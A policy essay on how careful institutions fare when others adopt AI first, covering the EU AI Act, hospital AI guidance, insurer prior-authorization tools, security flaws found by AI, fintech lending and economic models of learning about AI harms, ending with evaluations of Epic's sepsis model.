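Others set the terms for facial recognition, and few of them had used it. A state legislature and a wrongly arrested man have done more to limit police use of it than three of the world's largest technology companies. In 2008 Illinois passed a law requiring companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses nationwide. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition search wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the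 city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone.

### Setting rules without leading in use

The European Union (EU) has tried to do on a much larger scale what Illinois did. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2020), in *The Brussels Effect*, describes how EU rules spread beyond Europe without any treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow them, and it often finds it simpler to follow them everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

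- The market is too big to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and the power to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The thing they regulate cannot easily move away, as consumers cannot and capital can.
- Producing one version for the whole world is cheaper than producing two.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, meets the first four fairly well. Europe was not ahead in using AI at the time. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 13.5 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used it that year. The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in Europe, and it sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, document the systems, check data quality and make human oversight possible.

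The fifth condition holds for only some of these duties. Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the Act makes it clean up its training data, it will probably use the better model in Ohio as well, because training a second one costs money. But if the Act makes it tell applicants that software ranked them, it can show the notice in Paris and leave it out in Ohio. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung (2022) similarly predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's rules would spread for some kinds of AI system and some duties but not for all.

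The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Companies including Airbus had asked for a pause, and the technical standards for how developers should comply were late.

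This limits how much an institution can influence AI without using it. For at least 16 more months, companies will choose how to screen applicants and score borrowers, and customers will get used to their choices. Some multinational companies had already begun to prepare, and part of that work will remain useful. But companies that waited to see whether the EU was serious have saved money, and others may do the same before the next deadline.

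The delay in the technical standards matters most for the argument about adoption. A legislature can require a hiring tool to be accurate without having used one. But deciding what error rate is acceptable, on which test and for which applicants, requires experience with such tools. The companies that sell them and the employers that bought them early have much of that experience.

The Act also excludes military AI, so neither side in the Pentagon dispute could rely on European rules. The EU has a market of 450 million consumers, but it sets norms only where its law applies.

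### Careful early adopters who write the rules

Researchers at careful American institutions, several of which had built and tested clinical AI, started CHAI, the Joint Commission's partner on hospital guidance. The project began in the early 2020s at Duke, Stanford, Johns Hopkins, the Mayo Clinic and a few other institutions, and its early members included Microsoft and Google. Duke put its own tool for predicting sepsis into use in 2018, after its developers and nurses had worked out who would receive the alerts and what the recipients would do next.

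The guidance that CHAI and the Joint Commission published in September 2025 reflects that kind of experience. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. It takes practice to know that a tool can get worse after installation, when the patients change or the supplier updates the model, and that staff need a safe way to report it. Someone who had only read about AI might have just asked hospitals to test a tool before buying it.

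These hospitals are the best evidence for strategic early adoption because they adopted early, stayed careful and gained influence over what others do. But they were rich and famous before they had any AI, and opinion leaders of the kind Rogers describes would probably have been listened to whenever they started. The hospitals supplied the content of the guidance, but much of the pressure to follow it comes from the Joint Commission, which doesn't treat patients or use clinical AI. The Commission published the guidance as voluntary, but its views can still matter to hospitals because it decides on their accreditation.

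Rules written by the best-equipped hospitals may suit those hospitals better than others. If accreditors made the guidance compulsory, a small hospital that cannot monitor its own AI tools would have to give them up, pay someone else to monitor them, or fill in the forms without doing the monitoring.

Critics also see self-interest. In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected to a plan for CHAI's network to run laboratories that would test other companies' AI, because some CHAI members compete with the companies they would be judging. The objection is fair if CHAI's members would approve products, but much weaker if they only publish advice that anyone may ignore.

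### Do the first standards stick?

Who writes the first rules matters more when those rules are hard to replace. The best-known argument that early standards can last is Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which traces the usual keyboard layout to the 1870s, when designers were trying to stop typewriter bars from jamming. Later machines did not jam in the same way, but the layout stayed.

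David gave three reasons that together explain how a keyboard layout with only a small early lead can become locked in. First, keyboards and typists' skills have to match, so employers bought the layout that most typists knew, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. Second, the system became cheaper for each user as more people joined it, because schools could teach everybody one layout. Third, retraining was expensive, so people rarely reversed their choice. He added that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found a rival keyboard, designed by August Dvorak, so much faster that retraining typists paid for itself within about ten days.

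Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study was badly documented and compared dissimilar groups of typists, and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's layout, and later research found the layout only a few percent faster. If these findings are right, QWERTY lasted because it was good enough, which makes it a poor example of a bad standard surviving, even though it is the most famous one.

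They also objected on economic grounds. Switching standards has costs, so an existing standard is not a mistake just because someone can design a better one. If the benefits of switching exceed the costs, somebody can make money by organising the switch.

To illustrate David's trap, suppose 100 hospitals report errors by AI scribes in the same format. A better format would save each hospital $15,000 over five years, but only if the others use it too, because the point of reporting is to compare results. Switching costs each hospital $10,000, and a hospital that switches alone loses that money. So none of them switch, although together they would gain a net $500,000.

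Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a supplier to notice the $500,000 net gain from switching. It could offer to pay the hospitals' $1 million in switching costs if they all signed and paid a fee of $12,000 each. Each hospital would come out $3,000 ahead, and the supplier would earn $200,000. If switching cost $20,000 per hospital, no such offer would work, but keeping the old format would then be the right decision.

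Their reply is convincing for keyboards and file formats, but less so for norms. Nobody owns a norm about consent, so no company can charge for improving it. The people it harms may also not be the people who choose it. If the first hospitals in a city record patients without telling them, a better consent form would benefit the patients, but the hospitals would pay for it. A deal among hospitals works in the example because all the savings go to them. Where patients would gain most, someone with authority over the hospitals, such as an accreditor or a legislature, usually has to organise the change.

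So far, AI norms have changed easily. Google gave up its pledge on weapons within seven years, the EU moved its deadline days before it arrived, and the Pentagon began demanding "any lawful use" wording only months after signing its 2025 agreement with Anthropic. These norms were mostly written commitments, and few skills or machines had been built around them, unlike the keyboard layout. A careful institution that adopts AI early therefore cannot count on its rules lasting, and one that adopts it late has a fair chance of changing bad rules.

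A rule is harder to change once other things depend on it. A hospital can replace a paper consent form for AI scribes in an afternoon. But once the supplier has built the form into the record system's opening screen, trained 2,000 staff to click through it and based its storage of recordings on the answers, the hospital needs the supplier's help to ask patients a different question.

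## When others use AI against the careful institution

An insurer may use AI to refuse more of a hospital's payment requests, and criminals may use it to break into patient records. These uses can harm a hospital that is slow to adopt AI, while a neighbouring hospital's AI scribe does not. A bank has a similar problem if a rival's software can pick out the bank's safest borrowers and offer them a loan the same day.

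### How AI changes the cost of refusing care

American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that they must approve care before the patient receives it. A doctor who wants a scan of a patient's back sends the insurer a form and parts of the medical record. The insurer compares them with its policy and approves the scan, refuses it or asks for more information, while the patient waits.

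Prior authorization may cut medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, according to estimates in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026). But each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor or hospital $20 to $30. Requirements also vary by insurer. Four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3 percent of them.

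Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own, doctors and patients appeal 12 percent of refusals, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so many of the unchallenged refusals may be correct, but some of those patients are likely missing care that an appeal would have won.

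AI makes it cheaper both to refuse requests and to appeal refusals. Suppose an insurer would spend $45 reviewing each request for a $600 scan and would refuse one in twenty. Refusals would save it $30 per request on average, which is less than the review costs. If AI cuts the cost of a review to $10, the insurer gains $20 per request on average and has a reason to require approval for every such scan.

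On the hospital's side, suppose an appeal has a 60 percent chance of overturning the refusal of a $150 test, so it is worth $90 on average. A hospital that would have to spend $100 of staff time writing the appeal will let the refusal stand, while one that can draft it with AI for $10 will appeal. The hospital without AI therefore faces more reviews and still leaves small refusals unchallenged.

Insurers took up these tools early. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. Among large health insurers in 16 states, 84 percent used AI for some operational purpose, 44 percent to decide claims and 37 percent for prior authorization. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the survey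 covered 93 insurers, so about 34 used AI for prior authorization.

Fewer than a quarter of the insurers told doctors and hospitals when they had used AI. A hospital that receives a refusal usually can't tell whether software was involved. Many states and plans require a medical professional to review each refusal, but a reviewer who starts from an AI summary may already lean towards the answer it suggests. Software that learns from an insurer's past decisions can also repeat the insurer's mistakes.

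Many insurers do not record how accurate their models are or test them for bias, and one large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues think is too many to oversee properly. This is fair support, in the insurance industry, for premise 4, that early adopters are less careful. Not all the hospitals on the other side are careful either, since many skip local evaluation.

### Are hospitals behind?

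Many hospital executives think careful adoption of AI hands influence to less careful institutions. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital revenue cycle teams evolve as AI 'arms race' heats up*, Aron Klein of Carle Health, an eight-hospital system in Illinois, says insurers are "definitely ahead" because they are larger and have more to spend.

Healthcare Dive reported the same complaint from an industry conference in 2024. At Providence, a chain of 51 hospitals, initial refusals and underpayments had risen by more than half over two years as insurers began to use AI more heavily, though the timing does not prove that AI caused the rise. Providence estimated that building its own tools would take two to three years, so it signed a ten-year contract with R1, a company that manages hospital billing. This resembles the hurried adoption that Vaintrob warns about, because Providence accepted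 a long commitment to get the capability quickly.

Surveys differ on how far insurers are ahead of providers in using AI. DataSpring found that nearly 60 percent of medical insurance plans used AI in 2025, compared with 25 percent of providers, a group that may include small practices as well as hospitals. But in the 2025 hospital survey by Richwine and colleagues, 45 percent of hospitals used AI for billing codes and 30 percent used it for authorizations. The 30 percent is not far below the insurers' 37 percent, although that figure is a year older and insurers' use has probably risen since. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, cites another survey in which 37 percent of health systems, and 48 percent of large ones, used generative AI in billing and payment work.

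Hospitals may even have outspent insurers. Roy and S K, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, cite a Menlo Ventures estimate that health systems spent about $1 billion on AI in 2025 and insurers about $50 million. Menlo, which invests in AI companies, surveyed 700 executives. Its figure for insurers looks too low, since UnitedHealth Group alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, and Menlo may have missed much of what insurers build for themselves. UnitedHealth's insurance arm has spent its AI money mainly on customer service, so neither figure measures the contest over payment very well.

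Hospitals as a group are probably a little behind insurers in using AI for authorizations but well advanced in using it for billing. Small hospitals are much further behind. The American Hospital Association reports that 86 percent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. Automated billing was the fastest-growing use, up 25 percentage points in a year. The hospitals most exposed to insurers' AI are therefore mostly short of money rather than unusually cautious.

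### Does matching the insurers help patients?

Hospitals help patients directly when they use AI to send complete authorization requests. Insurers refuse some requests only because a form lacks a test result or names the wrong plan, and software can catch these errors before the doctor sends the form. The pharmacy company Optum Rx reported 68 percent fewer refusals for missing information and 88 percent fewer appeals in a pilot at Cleveland Clinic. Optum was measuring its own product, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that such pilots are narrow and far from ready for general use.

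An institution gains much less from automating an argument when the other side automates it too. At the institute's workshop in January 2026, people from hospitals and insurers described "bot wars", in which software on each side multiplies the messages about a single request. One hospital representative said the review queue kept growing because bots can keep sending questions indefinitely. AI may have cut what each organisation spends on a request, but the institute found no evidence of savings across the system.

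Hospitals can spend a lot of effort getting insurers to pay claims they first refused. Insurers initially refuse more than 15 percent of Cleveland Clinic's claims, but less than 2 percent remain refused after appeals. Hospitals employ an average of 64 people on refusals and authorizations, according to TechTarget. Software that makes appeals cheaper could reduce that number, but if insurers respond by refusing more claims, hospitals will need the software just to do as well as they do now.

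A hospital's AI is most likely to hurt patients through billing. A hospital bills each visit using codes, and it earns more for codes that indicate more complex cases. AI scribes record details that a tired doctor would leave out, so more visits qualify for the higher codes. A study at the University of California, San Francisco found that doctors with scribes billed 5.8 percent more work units than doctors without them, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Doctors with scribes also saw 2.8 percent more patients, so roughly half of the increase came from billing more per visit. Insurers refused the same share of claims from both groups.

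The Peterson institute describes a health system that reportedly earned an extra $1,004 a month per provider with a scribe, about four times the UCSF figure. The $1,004 comes from a report on the returns made by customers of Suki, a scribe company with an obvious interest in the result.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, estimates that hospitals' AI coding tools cost insurers $942 million over two years. It says it saw no matching rise in treatment, which it would expect if patients were sicker. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports both this estimate and software suppliers' reply that they are correcting years of incomplete records. An earlier claims study by the association, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, found that inpatient costs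 per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and attributed a fifth of that, or about 1.8 percentage points, to higher coding without more care.

Hospitals reject these accusations, which the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls unsubstantiated. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes an official of the insurers' association who conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding", though she thought inflated coding more likely. Claims data alone cannot settle the question, because a correct high code and an inflated one look identical on a bill. Independent coders would have to read a sample of the medical records to settle it, but both sides have so far argued mostly from their own figures.

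Patients pay more even if every code is right. Someone who pays a fifth of each bill owes more when the same visit moves to a higher code, and premiums rise later. But hospitals with sicker patients may finally receive enough money to treat them.

Insurers have begun to respond by paying less for high codes in general, and these cuts can lower the income of a hospital that never used AI. Suppose two hospitals each bill $100 million a year. One installs coding software and its bills rise to $105 million. The insurer then cuts all payments by 5 percent. The hospital with the software receives $99.75 million, almost what it had before, and the other receives $95 million. The Peterson Health Technology Institute thinks this is a serious risk for small, rural and independent hospitals, although nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

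This is the clearest case so far of a careful institution losing money because others adopted AI. But if the second hospital buys the software too, the insurer can cut payments again, and everyone must also pay for the software. A better remedy, proposed at the Peterson workshop, is to lower prices only for practices whose coding suddenly jumps. Participants also suggested that hospitals disclose when AI helped choose a code.

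A hospital can't introduce those rules alone. In the meantime it can use AI for authorizations, which benefits its patients, and have human coders check a sample of its bills for codes that are too low as well as too high. It would then recover money it is owed without competing to bill higher codes.

States have started to limit how insurers use AI. Illinois does not allow an algorithm alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary, Texas can audit the software, and Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use it. These laws help even hospitals that have no AI, but KFF notes that most workers with insurance through their employer belong to plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules.

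### Attackers who need no approval

Criminals can try a new AI model on the day it comes out, and if it fails they lose about an afternoon's work. Before it can use a new tool, a hospital's security team has to check that the tool will not crash equipment on the wards, negotiate a contract, and connect the tool to computers that may be fifteen years old.

When a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers also learn that the flaw exists. A hospital that tests the fix for a month before installing it stays vulnerable for that month.

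A delay like this harmed the British health service in 2017. Microsoft released a fix in March for the flaw that the malicious program WannaCry exploited in May. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and that every infected organisation was running outdated or unpatched software. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

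Installing updates quickly has its own dangers. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. Organisations that updated promptly were more exposed than those that waited.

AI made this dilemma sharper in 2026. The number of software flaws recorded that year passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the rise. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of flaws, but at that rate, twice as many flaws means roughly twice as many exploited.

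Institutions are not fixing software flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count of it. The list showed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Some of those may have been fixed without a record, but the recorded share of 4 percent is very low.

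Rushing the repairs can also do damage. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on hurried repairs. If this can happen to an agency that specialises in security, a hospital has good reason to test a fix before installing it in an intensive care ward.

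### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders could gain time if AI developers gave them strong models before anyone else. Under a policy called differential access, the developer first judges how much a model would help an attacker. It releases a low-risk model widely and helps defenders adopt it. For a riskier model, it checks who its users are and gives trusted defenders more freedom than the general public. It offers the most dangerous models only to a few vetted organisations, perhaps through a supervised service.

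Which organisations get a model early matters because some of them protect everyone else. Suppose the maker of an operating system gets a model three months before its public release. It needs two months to find and repair the flaws the model reveals, and a hospital needs six more weeks to install the repairs. The hospital is then vulnerable for about two weeks after attackers get the model. If everyone had received the model on the same day, the hospital would have been vulnerable for three and a half months. The hospital gains most of this protection without using AI.

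A hospital cannot rely on the supplier alone. If it took three months to install the repairs instead of six weeks, it would be vulnerable for two months even with the head start.

Early access also has drawbacks. A rival developer may release something similar before the three months are over, or thieves may steal the model from one of the chosen defenders. Restricting a model too tightly can leave honest users weaker than criminals who got a copy elsewhere. The policy may widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, because water companies, schools and small hospitals are attractive targets but can rarely pass a demanding security check. Even if a water company passed, its only technician might not have time to use the model. The company would gain more from a security provider that uses the model for hundreds of customers.

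Anthropic's list of flaws suggests that defenders now have more trouble fixing flaws than finding them. An extra three months helps little if a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings receives 200 reports in a week. Developers and governments that want a head start to help defenders would probably also have to pay for some of the repairs.

A careful institution can also save time without dropping its tests. It can install a fix on a handful of ordinary office machines, watch them for a day, and then install it everywhere except on medical equipment, which needs a longer check. It also has to choose what to fix first. Suppose a hospital's team can fix 12 flaws a week and AI raises the number of new ones from 10 to 20. After a year, 416 flaws are waiting. If attackers use 1.4 percent of the 1,040 flaws that appeared, only about 15 are urgent, and the team has ample time to fix those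 if it can identify them. The American cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers are already using, which helps with this, though it comes too late for the first victims.

Some defensive AI is also safe to adopt early. A tool that warns staff about unusual network activity wastes a few minutes of their time when it is wrong. If the same tool can lock accounts by itself, it might shut a doctor out of a patient's record during an emergency. A hospital could turn on the warnings this month while it keeps testing the automatic locking.

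### Banks and lenders outside the banking rules

A cautious institution can also lose customers. Evidence from American mortgages shows regulated firms losing business to less regulated ones. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos and colleagues, 2018) studies "shadow banks", lenders that do not take deposits and therefore avoid many of the rules for banks. They made about 30 percent of home loans in 2007 and about half in 2015.

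Buchak and colleagues compared lending in places where new rules burdened banks to different degrees. Banks had to hold more capital against their loans, faced lawsuits over old mortgages, and in some cases moved to a stricter supervisor. Where these burdens were heaviest, local banks lent less and shadow banks filled part of the gap. To estimate the effect of technology, the researchers compared shadow banks that took applications online with other shadow banks, which faced similarly light rules. In their model of the market, regulation accounts for roughly 60 percent of the shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30 percent.

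This supports the fear that restrictions move business elsewhere, but it only weakly supports adopting technology faster. Matching the online lenders' websites would have addressed only the smaller cause, since a capital rule costs a bank the same however modern its software is. The technology was also mainly online applications, not AI, so the 30 percent is weak evidence of what a bank loses by testing an AI model for another year.

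The lenders that gained were not simply careless. Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, found that online lenders processed applications about 20 percent faster than others and that their borrowers did not default more often. Customers seem to have wanted speed, since Buchak and colleagues found that online lenders charged slightly higher rates, adding about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Shadow banks also sell most of their mortgages to buyers such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have government backing, so those loans must meet the buyers' standards even though bank supervisors do not oversee the lenders.

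AI could do more harm to a slow bank than online forms did, if it lets a rival pick out the more reliable borrowers. Suppose 4 of a bank's 100 borrowers will default. A rival with a better model wins 40 customers who will all repay. The bank is left with 60 borrowers, including the 4 who will default, so its default rate rises from 4 to 6.7 percent. The bank then has to charge more, which drives away more of its reliable customers.

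There is some evidence that AI can find such people. *Invisible Primes* (Marco Di Maggio and colleagues, 2022) studied an American lender whose model used information such as education and work history, and found that it lent to people with low credit scores who were unlikely to default. This is good for those borrowers, whom a bank relying on credit scores alone would have missed. But the study covers only one lender making personal loans, which is too little to show how much business banks are losing to AI overall.

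*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) applied machine learning to past American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from its better predictions. A lender can miss such a pattern if it doesn't test for it. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI model for unfair results, and that the model's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college counted against Black and Hispanic applicants.

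The Massachusetts case also shows how a regulator can reduce what a careful bank loses by waiting. The state applied its consumer protection law to a nonbank lender, which lost some of what it had saved by skipping the tests. Federal law requires every lender, bank or not, to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A careful bank loses less by following the rules when more of them apply to the loan, whatever type of company makes it. A bank can also speed up the parts of an application where mistakes are easy to correct, such as collecting payslips, while it tests the model that makes the decision.

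### When waiting is expensive

An AI scribe has to meet a fixed standard, but a defence against an opponent has to improve as the opponent's tools do, so one that worked last year may fail this year.

Some losses are also permanent. A hospital can appeal a refused payment, but it cannot take back patient records that criminals have published. A bank may win a borrower back, though probably not until that person next needs a mortgage.

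Even where delay is harmful, adopting AI is only useful if it counters what the other side is doing. Warning software can stop an intruder, but coding software does not stop an insurer from cutting payments and may provoke the next cut. The mortgage study suggests that an institution may blame its slow technology for losses that mostly have another cause.

A benefits agency that starts receiving payslips forged with AI has a strong reason to move quickly, because the forgeries arrive whether or not it is ready and money paid to a fraudster rarely comes back. Within weeks, it could install software that flags suspicious documents, provided that staff check each flagged payslip with the employer before refusing a claim. It would have no similar reason to hurry an AI system that decides how much each family receives. That system would not protect the agency from other people's use of AI, and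 a family that receives too little because of a mistake may not be able to pay its rent.

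## Is harm learned by using AI or by waiting?

The benefits agency that holds back an AI system for setting families' payments still has to find out whether the system makes mistakes. It can try the system on real claims, or wait while researchers and other agencies find the faults. Premise 5, that a careful institution could adopt early and stay careful, depends on which method works. If the agency can find the faults only by using the system, starting early is one way of being careful. If it can learn about them by waiting, starting early mostly exposes families to avoidable mistakes.

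### Two models of learning

The economist Joshua Gans makes the case for learning from use in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a planner decides how widely a society uses AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability µ, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b, so a planner who knew about the harm would stop. The planner can learn about it only from use. If AI is harmful and a share x of society uses it in the first period, the chance of noticing the harm by the end of that period is also x, so if a tenth of society uses it, the chance is one in ten.

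If the planner can stop at any time, full use brings b − µd in the first period and (1 − µ)b in the second, because the planner then keeps AI in use only if it is safe. Let δ, which is below 1, be the weight on the second period. Immediate full use beats no use when µ is below (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoffs give a plus.) Suppose the damage d is five times the benefit b, and the second period counts almost as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm µ were below 20 percent. A planner who learns from use should adopt it if µ is below about 33 percent, even though the first period brings an expected loss when µ is above 20 percent.

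Gans is more cautious about AI that society cannot give up once adopted. A planner who would have adopted it anyway should then start with less, because harmful AI would stay in place. A planner slightly too pessimistic to adopt it may still begin on a small scale to learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow adoption. They model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that are using it by then will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn about the risk as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

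In their illustration, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8 percent. Half of the sectors using the technology could not go back to the old one. The best path starts slowly and speeds up, reaching full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent a year.

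Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because, when the gains keep growing for decades, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage they cause.

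Both models recommend some caution when adoption is hard to reverse, so they differ mainly in how they assume people learn about harm. Gans shows this by changing his own model so that people learn by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". Learning then gives the planner no reason to speed up, and it gives an optimistic planner a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use in a few sectors might teach people how to use a technology safely, but they leave that question to later work.

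Neither assumption suits every harm. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well for products such as medicines but less well where AI interacts with human behavior. A hospital can measure a sepsis model's accuracy on past patients' records without showing anyone an alert. But it has to send alerts to find out whether nurses start to ignore them.

### The same decision in numbers

An invented example shows how much it matters whether an agency learns of harm by using AI or by waiting. Suppose full use of an AI system is worth 1 point a year for two years if the system is safe. There is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case a year of full use brings a net loss of 4 points.

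If the agency uses the system for every claim at once, the first year is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average. By the end of that year the agency knows whether the system is harmful, and stops if it is. The second year is therefore worth 0.7, and the total is 0.2.

A pilot on 10 percent of claims incurs a tenth of the first-year loss, or 0.05. If the pilot reveals the truth, the second year is again worth 0.7, for a total of 0.65. Sometimes the harm continues after a pilot ends, perhaps because the agency has already passed people's debts to a collection company. That lowers the total by an average of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, to 0.53.

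An agency that waits while others' use reveals the truth loses nothing in the first year and gains 0.7 in the second. If the others' experience applies to its own claims only half the time, the average gain from waiting falls to 0.35. The rest of the time, the agency learns nothing and doesn't use the system, because using it would still lose 0.5 on average.

| | Harm ends when use ends | Harm continues |
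|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 10 percent pilot, then full use if safe | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Wait, and others' experience always applies | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wait, and it applies half the time | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Waiting is better than the pilot only if others' experience applies at least 93 percent of the time, or 76 percent if the pilot's harm continues. An agency with ordinary claims and a common product might come close to that, but one with unusual claimants or records would not.

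The pilot does so well because it always reveals whether use causes harm. On Gans's assumption, a 10 percent pilot would detect harm only 10 percent of the time. A clean result would lower the chance of harm from 30 to about 28 percent, which is still too high to go ahead, so the pilot would lose 0.05. Full use at once would then be the better way to learn if the harm ended when use did. If the harm persisted, the agency should stay out. The pilot beats full use if it would detect harm at least 63 percent of the time.

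An agency may prefer to let neighbouring agencies try an AI system first. Gans points out that when one country can learn from another's use of AI, each tends to do too little learning of its own. If every benefits agency waited for another to try the system, none of them would learn from using it.

### How much a small test finds

The case for early but careful adoption therefore depends on small tests finding most of the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the chance of learning something as rising with the number of testers until it reaches certainty at some threshold. With one plausible setting of the model, if 1,000 testers would settle the question, 250 would have a 50 percent chance of settling it.

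They recommend that a regulator either allow a product's release or require a test on a limited group and use the results to decide whether to permit wider release or withdraw the product. They want the regulator to decide because developers tend to expect less harm than everyone else does. An institution has a similar problem when the team that proposed an AI tool also judges whether its pilot succeeded.

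The rarer a fault is, the larger a test must be to find it. If an AI scribe invents something in one note out of 20, a hundred notes will almost certainly include an example. If a benefits system makes a ruinous mistake for one claimant in 1,000, a pilot on 300 claimants has only a 26 percent chance of including a case, while a pilot on 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. Someone must also check each result closely enough to notice the mistake.

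Some harms take time to show, however many people use a tool. Caseworkers who stop calculating payments by hand may lose the skill over several years, and a six-month pilot would miss that. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning from use and learning from the passage of time together. They recommend that regulators cap how much use can grow in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. If an agency starts with 5 percent of claims and at most doubles that every quarter, it can reach at most 80 percent after a year, with four chances to stop.

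Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, argues for small early trials for a reason unrelated to harm. When AI improves quickly and an installation is partly irreversible, a firm that commits now may be stuck with a product that is soon out of date, but a pilot lets it start building its own skill. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the argument rests on a model, without data on actual firms.

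All of these models assume that somebody acts on what the test or early use reveals. But in several well-documented failures, institutions either did not test or learned of the harm and carried on.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis tool in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reported an AUC of 0.63, which means the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. The tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 percent of hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

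Epic had reported much better accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers thought Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Local evaluation before the alerts went live could have revealed this, so the main failing was skipping it. Early adoption made the problem worse because the first buyers had no independent studies to consult.

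Waiting for other hospitals' results would have helped only partly. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside tests of the first version of the sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good. A hospital that relied on the best result could have bought a tool that was useless on its own wards.

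Epic released a second version in November 2022 and trained it on each hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With alerts set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That was roughly double the first version's share, but most alerts were still false.

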